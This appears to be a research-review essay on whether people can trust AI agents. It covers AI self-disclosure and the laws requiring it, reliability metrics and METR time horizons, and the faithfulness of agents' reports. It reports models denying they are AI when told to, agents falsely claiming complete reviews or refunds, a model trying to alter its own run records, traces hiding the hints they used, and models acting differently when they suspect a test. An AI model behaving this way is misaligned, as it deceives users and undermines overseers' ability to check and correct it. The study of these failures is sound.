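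Scammers instruct models to hide that they are AIs. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending a victim before asking for money, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona and asked each model five plain questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 replies.

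All three models are old, and two of them were among the least truthful in *RealityTest*. Still, the result is consistent with how Opus 4.6, a newer model with much better default behaviour, responded when the researchers told it to hide that it was an AI.

Asking an agent whether it is an AI can even leave a person worse off. Gressel and colleagues also had volunteers chat for a week with a partner that was secretly an AI. One volunteer became suspicious and asked whether the partner was using AI to answer. The agent replied that it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it.

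### What an answer is worth

Suppose the traveller thinks the airline's voice is equally likely to be a clerk or an AI. She asks, and the voice claims to be human. A clerk would always say this. If an AI would say it 35% of the time, the probability that she is talking to an AI falls from 50% to 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 26%. If the airline has told its AI to hide that it is an AI, and it claims to be human 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%, so she learns almost nothing from the answer. She also does not know which of these rates applies.

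An admission is much better evidence than a denial, because a human clerk has little reason to pretend to be a program. But even a truthful admission does not establish which AI is answering.

Models are also unreliable about who developed them. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 41 commercial models in *Just Ask* and found that 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Six of the 11 never named the right one, however the question was worded, while three corrected themselves when challenged with information about the service they were running on. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained other companies' model outputs.

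A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of model substitution. A customer who pays for a DeepSeek model and gets the answer "OpenAI made me" may still be using the DeepSeek model. A right name is also weak evidence, since an operator can dictate it, as Cai and colleagues showed. The count of 11 itself depends on accurate labels. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through an intermediary, so if a supplier had substituted another model, an answer they marked wrong could have been correct.

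Newer models misidentify themselves less often, at least in some families. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with indirect questions. The share of conversations in which a model plainly misidentified itself ranged from 0% to 82%. It fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. If this continues, a wrong name will become a stronger sign of substitution, but a correct name will remain weak evidence against it.

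### Who should disclose

Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should build disclosure into the model. An operator can leave out an on-screen label, as a scammer would, and a phone call can't display one. Tools that detect synthetic speech are difficult to run during a live call. A model trained to answer truthfully would, in principle, do so in every product that uses it.

Their proposal is modest, because the model would have to disclose that it is an AI only when someone asks directly, and it could still play a role. They would let a companion answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", since a program can perform that role, but not to "Are you a human?" They considered a standard safe phrase that would always make an AI identify itself, but rejected it because many people would not know the phrase, small variations might not work, and attackers would know exactly which response to train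 away.

The main difficulty is that no tested model reliably discloses that it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues say operators could not remove disclosure that is built into the model, yet in their experiments one sentence suppressed it. They suggest stronger training, including training against prompts that order the model to hide that it is an AI. That could work for models that operators rent from a developer. But a criminal who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop disclosing, so the main benefit would be protection from careless or mildly dishonest companies.

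Disclosure on request also does not help people who do not ask. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of kidnapping scams that use a cloned voice. A parent who hears what sounds like their terrified child is unlikely to ask whether it is an AI.

Operators are better placed to help these people. An airline knows when a program is answering its phones and can announce this at the start of every call. But on-screen notices are easy to miss, and people stop noticing familiar ones. An operator that expects customers to react badly to an AI also has a reason to make the notice inconspicuous or leave it out.

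Role-play is the best argument against constant reminders. A user who asks a companion app to play a ship's captain already knows that the captain is a program, and repeated notices would spoil the story. Disclosure on request would interrupt the story only when she asked. Her character might also ask the captain whether he is human, and the model would have to judge whether she sincerely wanted to know. When in doubt, it should tell the truth, because spoiling a scene does little harm and a false denial could mislead someone who has lost track of what she is talking to.

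But the user's consent covers only herself. If she has the same agent phone an airline and pose as her husband, the clerk has not agreed to any role-play.

A notice from the operator reaches people who would never ask whether they are talking to an AI, and a model that answers truthfully protects those who do ask when the operator has given no notice. There is a good case for requiring both, and for having developers prevent operators from ordering a model to claim sincerely that it is human.

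### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that inform people when they are interacting directly with an AI (European Commission, 2026). Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A travel start-up that builds a ticket agent on a rented model could therefore be the provider, although it did not train the model.

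The duty to disclose under Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not anyone asks, so an agent that is truthful only when questioned would not satisfy it. According to the law firm Sidley, the duty has exceptions for cases where the use of AI is already obvious and for certain law enforcement systems. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* points out that the Commission's final guidelines give the first exception a limited scope. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to a summary published by Mondaq.

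The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed only some of the Article 50 duties (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026). Generative systems that were on the market before 2 August have a deadline of 2 December 2026 for adding machine-readable marks to their output (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). These marks help software detect AI-generated content, but they would not tell a caller that she is talking to an AI.

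California's bot law, SB 1001, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot that poses as a human to induce a commercial transaction or influence an election. An owner that discloses the bot avoids liability, according to *AB 410*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the law. An airline's sales bot that pretended to be a clerk could break the law, but a bot that only chatted with lonely people probably would not. SB 1001 took effect in July 2019 and remains in force. The amending bill passed the Assembly but stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*.

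Another California law, SB 243, has covered companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Their operators must clearly tell users that they are interacting with an AI, but the law excludes bots used solely for customer service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. Unlike earlier bot disclosure laws, it lets individuals sue, according to National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026). SB 1001 covers customer service, where most people in the UK survey had been unsure, only when the bot is trying to bring about a transaction or influence a vote.

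## Repeated-run tests of reliability

A traveller may know that her ticket agent is an AI, which model it runs and who operates it, and still not know whether it will book the right flight next time. In most tests of agents, testers run each task once and report the share the agent completed, which measures its average performance. They have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out how dependable it is.

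### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten kinds of booking many times. Agent A always completes eight of them and never completes the other two, which involve passengers travelling with pets. Agent B has an 80% chance of completing each of the ten. Both have an average success rate of 80%.

One way to tell them apart is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. For five attempts, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

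Another is outcome consistency, which measures how far an agent gets the same result, success or failure, when it repeats a task. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, then

outcome consistency = the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
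| pass^5 (all of five attempts succeed) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass@5 (at least one of five attempts succeeds) | 0.80 | over 0.99 |

These figures use the agents' true success rates, which testers have to estimate. Using only a few runs makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. If B attempts a task five times, it will succeed every time in about a third of such tests, and will then look perfectly consistent on that task. On average, five runs give B an outcome consistency of 0.49 instead of 0.36. The excess is 4p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs, so with 50 runs the average falls to 0.37. An agent that succeeds at random half of the time should score 0, but five runs give it 0.2 on average.

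If each of the traveller's next five trips is equally likely to be any of the ten kinds, both agents have the same 33% chance of booking all five correctly. But once she notices A's trouble with pets, she can work around it, as with the hyphen fault, while B's failures have no such pattern.

B has an advantage when failures are easy to spot and do no harm, because it can try again. A second attempt would raise its success rate to 96%, while A would fail the same bookings again. Inconsistency is therefore less of a problem in programming, where automatic tests can reject a faulty attempt, than in buying non-refundable tickets.

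### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues carried out the broadest of these tests in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They looked at how engineers define reliability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, and found four recurring dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then defined twelve measures to cover these dimensions.

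Consistency has four metrics. One measures outcome consistency, and the others measure whether an agent uses the same kinds of action on each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that spends 50 times as much on one run as on another run of the same task is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy. If a ticket agent completes 80% of bookings normally and 72% when customers word the same requests differently, its robustness to wording is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the same ratio for technical faults, such as a server that times out, and for changes in data formats, such as a new way of writing dates. They cap each ratio at 1.

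Predictability depends on how informative an agent's stated confidence is. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. But if an agent says "80%" about every booking and gets 80% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated and the traveller still can't tell which tickets to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination. They pair every success with every failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success.

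The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. For each task, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the stated confidence and squares the difference. The score is 1 minus the average of these squares. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its bookings and always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% confidence in its successful bookings and 30% in its failed ones scores 0.98.

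For safety, they measure how often an agent keeps to its rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of its bookings scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation in 4%, although an airline would much prefer the second agent.

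Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because a rare disaster would barely affect an average, and instead treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores.

### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings or issuing refunds for simulated customers. An earlier study had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

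Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the testers set the model's temperature to zero to minimize randomness in its choice of words. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations, and ran tests with injected faults and altered data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and another language model checked the record for broken rules.

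Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even as accuracy rose considerably. The individual measures moved differently:

| Measure | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Noticeably better, especially in Claude models |
| Keeping to the rules | Far fewer violations, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common kind |
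| Outcome consistency | Still low, with no reliable improvement across both benchmarks |
| Telling successes from failures | Generally better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse |
| Robustness to rewording | Modestly better, with large differences between models |
| Robustness to faults and new formats | Close to the maximum for most models, old and new |

A recent model's stated confidence is therefore a better guide to its overall error rate than an older model's was. On open-ended tasks, though, it is not a much better guide to which answers are wrong.

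Agents generally used the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more in their approach. Models that reason before answering were usually more reliable than those that do not, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

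### How well the conclusion holds up

The finding that outcomes vary from run to run is fairly well supported. Consistency estimates from five runs are too high on average, so the true values are probably lower than the published ones. The tests also set the temperature to zero, which removes a major source of variation that many commercial products leave in.

However, some of the variation may come from the tests themselves. Agents working on GAIA browse the live web, where pages can change between runs, and a language model plays the customer in τ-bench. Each τ-bench run also has only 26 tasks, so a different outcome on one task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points.

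Faulty answer keys do not seem to explain the low consistency. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was higher on the sound tasks. Calibration was also better, because the faulty keys had made agents look overconfident when they were right. Consistency did not reliably rise, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is consistent even if it is marked wrong each time.

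The claim that overall reliability has barely improved is weaker, because it depends on how the measures are weighted. Predictability makes up a third of the total and outcome consistency only a ninth. Another ninth measures whether the agent takes similar steps each time, which matters to an auditor but probably not to a traveller who gets the right ticket either way. Robustness to faults and to new formats makes up two-ninths, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so that part of the total could hardly rise. Rabanser and colleagues say their choice of measures is subjective and that users should look at the ones relevant to their case.

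The high scores for handling faults may also reflect an easy test. The testers injected a fault into 20% of calls to outside tools, but in the published pseudocode the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times. The chance of recovery is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so only about 2% of all calls would end in an error that the agent had to handle. An agent booking tickets would have to do more than these tests required if an airline's site stayed down for an hour.

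Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might have produced different results. The safety results depend on a language model's judgements, which can be wrong. A model that detects signs of a test may also follow the rules more closely than it would in ordinary use.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

One objection is that reliability needs no separate measurement. An agent that succeeds at everything is consistent by definition, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always claims to be certain. On this view, developers should improve capability, and reliability will follow.

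Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for perfect agents but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in very different ways, as A and B do. They expect agents to remain imperfect, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

The objection is stronger for some measures than for others. Outcome consistency tends to rise with accuracy once an agent is mostly successful. An agent with the same success rate on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.36 if that rate is 80%, 0.81 if it is 95% and 0.96 if it is 99%. But an agent can score well on a benchmark's original wording and badly on a customer's wording, and high accuracy on the original would not reveal this. The results for smaller models are also hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency simply follows from capability.

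Harder benchmarks are a weaker reply, because a traveller does not need an agent that is reliable on the hardest tasks researchers can devise. She needs to know whether the tasks she delegates have become easy for it, and a measure of capability that accounts for task difficulty can help her find out.

### What a time horizon tells a user

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes such a measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that METR predicts an agent will complete successfully half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

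Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that someone can hand over a 27-hour job and expect to get it back finished, since an agent at its 50% horizon fails as often as it succeeds. A user who needs a higher success rate has to choose much shorter tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that connects the two. In a slightly simplified form, it is

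p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, the 90% horizon would be about 9 minutes and the 99% horizon about half a minute.

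METR does not publish 99% horizons, and the half-minute figure should not be taken literally. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow similarly to the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if they do, agents would reach a success rate suitable for buying tickets unattended only on tasks far shorter than the headline figure suggests.

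The 50% horizon can also grow rapidly while failures on everyday tasks decline more slowly. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, five times GPT-5's, and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. On tasks that take a person 25 minutes, its curve gives a success rate of about 88%, compared with 80% for GPT-5. This comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and calculations between the two measurements, but it suggests how METR's steep trend and the modest gains that Rabanser and colleagues found could both be real.

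A 50% success rate also does not show which of the two agents described above a model resembles. METR reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and got mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was about one half, its outcome consistency was roughly 0.67 and its pass^5 about 0.34, so it was more like A than B. However, "always" may overstate its reliability, because METR runs each task about six times, and an agent with a 90% success rate would pass all six more than half of the time.

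The horizons are uncertain. METR found that leaving out its publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. In another check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, which lowered the 50% horizon to 9 hours and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The effect was so large because the model had occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy, and those failures had flattened the fitted curve. An agent capable of 12-hour jobs can therefore still fail a five-minute one, which users might not expect.

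The growth trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. A reanalysis by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different gains in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

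Finally, METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and software can usually check the result. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Booking a flight involves both kinds of task, because a program can check the date and the price, but not whether a six-hour layover is worth saving 30 euros.

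### Newer models on real work

Rabanser and colleagues tested only models released before June 2026, and later models are considerably more capable. Some evidence on how these later models perform comes from companies that gave them real work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two models in the title rank highest on Epoch's index of general capability, so the models with the top benchmark scores were still not dependable at this work.

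Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to company figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. A manager could use this difference much as the traveller uses agent A's trouble with pets, by delegating the checks to agents and the inference code to people. The percentages do not show whether the agents would succeed at the same tasks on a second attempt.

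In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares this kind of data with METR's measure. He estimates that, for the same models, 80% horizons based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

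The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index instead of using METR's own measurements. Staff may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, and METR timed people who were new to the task and would need longer than an experienced employee. Even if the gap were a quarter as large, an operator could not predict an agent's reliability at work from its benchmark horizon.

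### Who checks the output

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person, who approves their output, from agents that replace the person and whose output is final. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement. In their view, coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because people review their output.

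Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 bookings and gets 100 of them wrong. If a clerk reviews them all and catches 95% of the errors, five bad tickets get through. An agent working alone would need a success rate of 99.5% to do as well. If the clerk is tired and catches only 60%, 40 bad tickets get through, and an agent working alone could match that with 96%. The clerk's reliability therefore matters as much as the agent's. The clerk's reliability also varies with the kind of error, since a wrong date is visible on the ticket but a missed cheaper fare is not.

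Reviewing everything takes time, so an operator may prefer to review only the doubtful cases. Selective review depends on discrimination. Suppose an agent makes 100 bookings, ten of them wrong, and a clerk checks the 30 about which it was least confident. If eight of the wrong bookings are among those 30, the clerk misses two. If the agent's confidence is uninformative, the clerk will find about three and miss about seven. Discrimination has not improved on GAIA, which suggests that selective review is still risky for open-ended tasks.

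A second agent could review the work, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. If each missed 10% of problems independently, only 1% would escape both. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running the same model often failed together, so multiplying their error rates underestimates how many problems both will miss.

An agent can also reduce the need for review by stopping when it is unsure. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. By that definition, an agent that handed every booking to a person would be perfectly reliable without completing any, so an operator also needs to know how many tasks the agent finishes by itself.

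An operator needs more than a general score before letting an agent work unattended. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will operate, and evidence from those conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet supply all of this for agents in general, because an agent may encounter any web page or instruction. They want to measure behaviour first and refine the definitions later, and they hope developers will publish the results alongside accuracy scores.

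The stricter approach is already practical for a narrow job. The travel start-up could limit the agent to simple return flights on one airline's site and define failure as a wrong name, date, city or price. By the same calculation as for the earlier 300 bookings, about 3,000 bookings without a failure would put the failure rate below one in 1,000. Pan and colleagues add that such evidence applies only to the exact system tested, so the start-up would have to retest the affected parts whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the tools.

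## Tests of whether an agent's account of its work is true

The travel start-up can count 3,000 bookings without a failure only if it can tell whether each one succeeded. The easiest source of that information is the agent itself, which usually finishes a job by telling its user what it did. Researchers who compared such reports with what the agents did found that many of the reports were wrong.

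### Three records of one booking

The software that runs an agent logs the agent's actions, and the airline's server keeps a separate log. The model writes a reasoning trace as it works and a summary when it finishes. Suppose the summary for the traveller reads "I compared every Friday fare and booked the cheapest with a checked bag." The software's log might show that the agent opened only three of the nine fares, and the trace might contain a guess that the other six would cost more.

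| Record | Who produces it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The software running the agent, or the site it visits | Some actions may be missing, and a command that ran may not have worked |
| Reasoning trace | The model, while it works | It may omit what drove a decision, or justify the decision afterwards |
| Summary | The model, for its user | It may describe work the agent never did, or leave out a gap |

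Logs are usually the best evidence of what an agent did because the model does not write them. But *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, warns that agents may use tools and edit files outside the chat log, so someone who finds no edit in the log could wrongly conclude that the agent made none. A log is also less dependable if the agent can write to it. OpenAI has reported that agents running its GPT-6 Astra model tried to alter their own run records, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

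### Planting a hint

A trace is faithful if the steps in it correspond to the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe directly, so researchers plant something that they expect to affect the answer:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They keep the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
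4. They count how many of those traces mention the hint.

If a hint changes 50 of a model's 200 answers to C, and the traces for 20 of those 50 answers mention the hint, the model scores 40%. The other 150 questions do not count, because the hint probably did not affect their answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention the hints they use. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

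These scores may make traces look less informative than they are. A model can copy an answer from a hint without reasoning, so the trace has little to record. The test also covers only influences that the researchers thought to plant.

Other tests alter the trace or the question. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut traces short or inserted errors into them. Models could still reach the right answer, which suggests that they did not always depend on the written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used no planted hints and looked for contradictions. If a model answers yes both to "Is flight A longer than flight B?" and to "Is flight B longer than flight A?", and justifies each answer differently, at least one justification is suspect. Models trained to reason before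 answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Even a faithful trace may be of little use for spotting trouble. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work showing that models can appear faithful yet remain hard to monitor because their traces omit key factors. Much recent research therefore measures monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

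The institute published results on the newest models on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One is the agents' need to write their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was problems that would take the student about six minutes. Choosing between nine air fares is much easier than either, so a model could make that choice without leaving any reasoning to read.

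### Reports of work that never happened

Hint tests examine a model's reasons, but a traveller more often needs to know whether the agent did what its summary describes. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with five file-review jobs, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's working memory, and the researchers instructed the agent to report how it had scoped its review. They then used the log to see which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if at least one line found only in that file had reached the model.

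Even by this lenient standard, the 12 models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted the gap in 19.6%.

Models misled their users in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but in another 65.9% its report neither claimed a complete review nor disclosed the gap. Claude Opus 5 produced no reports of this second kind, but falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs. A test that checked only for false statements would have rated Grok-4.6 by far the most honest model.

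The gaps mattered because the researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

Telling agents to share the work with subagents, copies that each take part of a job, led them to read more files but did not make their reports more honest. When the review was still incomplete, the agents hid the gap in their report in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model.

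These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false reports. They also refined the jobs by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and compared the claims in each report with records of what the agent had done before writing it. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went further than the records supported. Not all of these claims were false. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, so the rate inside companies could differ.

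The false claims often accompanied real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. In a separate set of 339 claims, drawn from cases where an agent backed down after a user challenged it, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. Users needed a median of three more messages to sort out such a problem.

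### When the customer sees a confirmation

False reports also occur in customer service. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 simulated conversations with agents based on eight models. In one conversation, an airline agent announced a refund of $686, but the airline's database contained no refund. Software checked the database after every conversation, so whether a task counted as failed did not depend on what the agent said.

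In 45% of the failed airline conversations, or about one in ten of all airline conversations, the agent told the customer that it had succeeded. If the agents also announced every real success, about 11% of the confirmations customers received were false. The true figure may be lower, since this benchmark is the successor to τ-bench and may share some of its faulty airline tasks.

False claims made up only 3% of failures in telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently, for example by looking at a phone. Advani suggests that the customer's ability to check may discourage false claims, but warns that the study included only one such setting, which also differed from the others in other ways.

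Reasoning did not prevent false reports. The worst model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2. In its traces, the Qwen model reasoned that the action should have worked, without checking the database, and then moved on to informing the customer.

A second model is a poor safeguard if it judges by the same confident language that misleads the customer. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when given a full description of the task. A simple word-counting program trained on labelled conversations did much better. When each method could send 10% of conversations to a person for review, the program caught 72% of the false claims of success and the best judge caught 13%.

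Training may explain why agents overstate their work. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders reward reports that look successful without checking the work, a model can learn that claiming to have finished is easier than finishing. They did not test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so the training did not carry over to long reviews.

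### When a model suspects a test

Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网 also reports this figure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

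Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of jobs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see it break the rule in about 1.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real jobs, it will break the rule in 8.2% of those. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

The 1% and 10% are invented, and they can't be derived from the 96%, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. The 96% is therefore a reason to be less confident that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

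Safety tests can also make agents look worse than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results a great deal, and giving it a wrong objective moved them in the opposite direction from giving it the right one.

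In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). This is compatible with the earlier result, despite seeming to contradict it, because the added line also hinted at what the test measured. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

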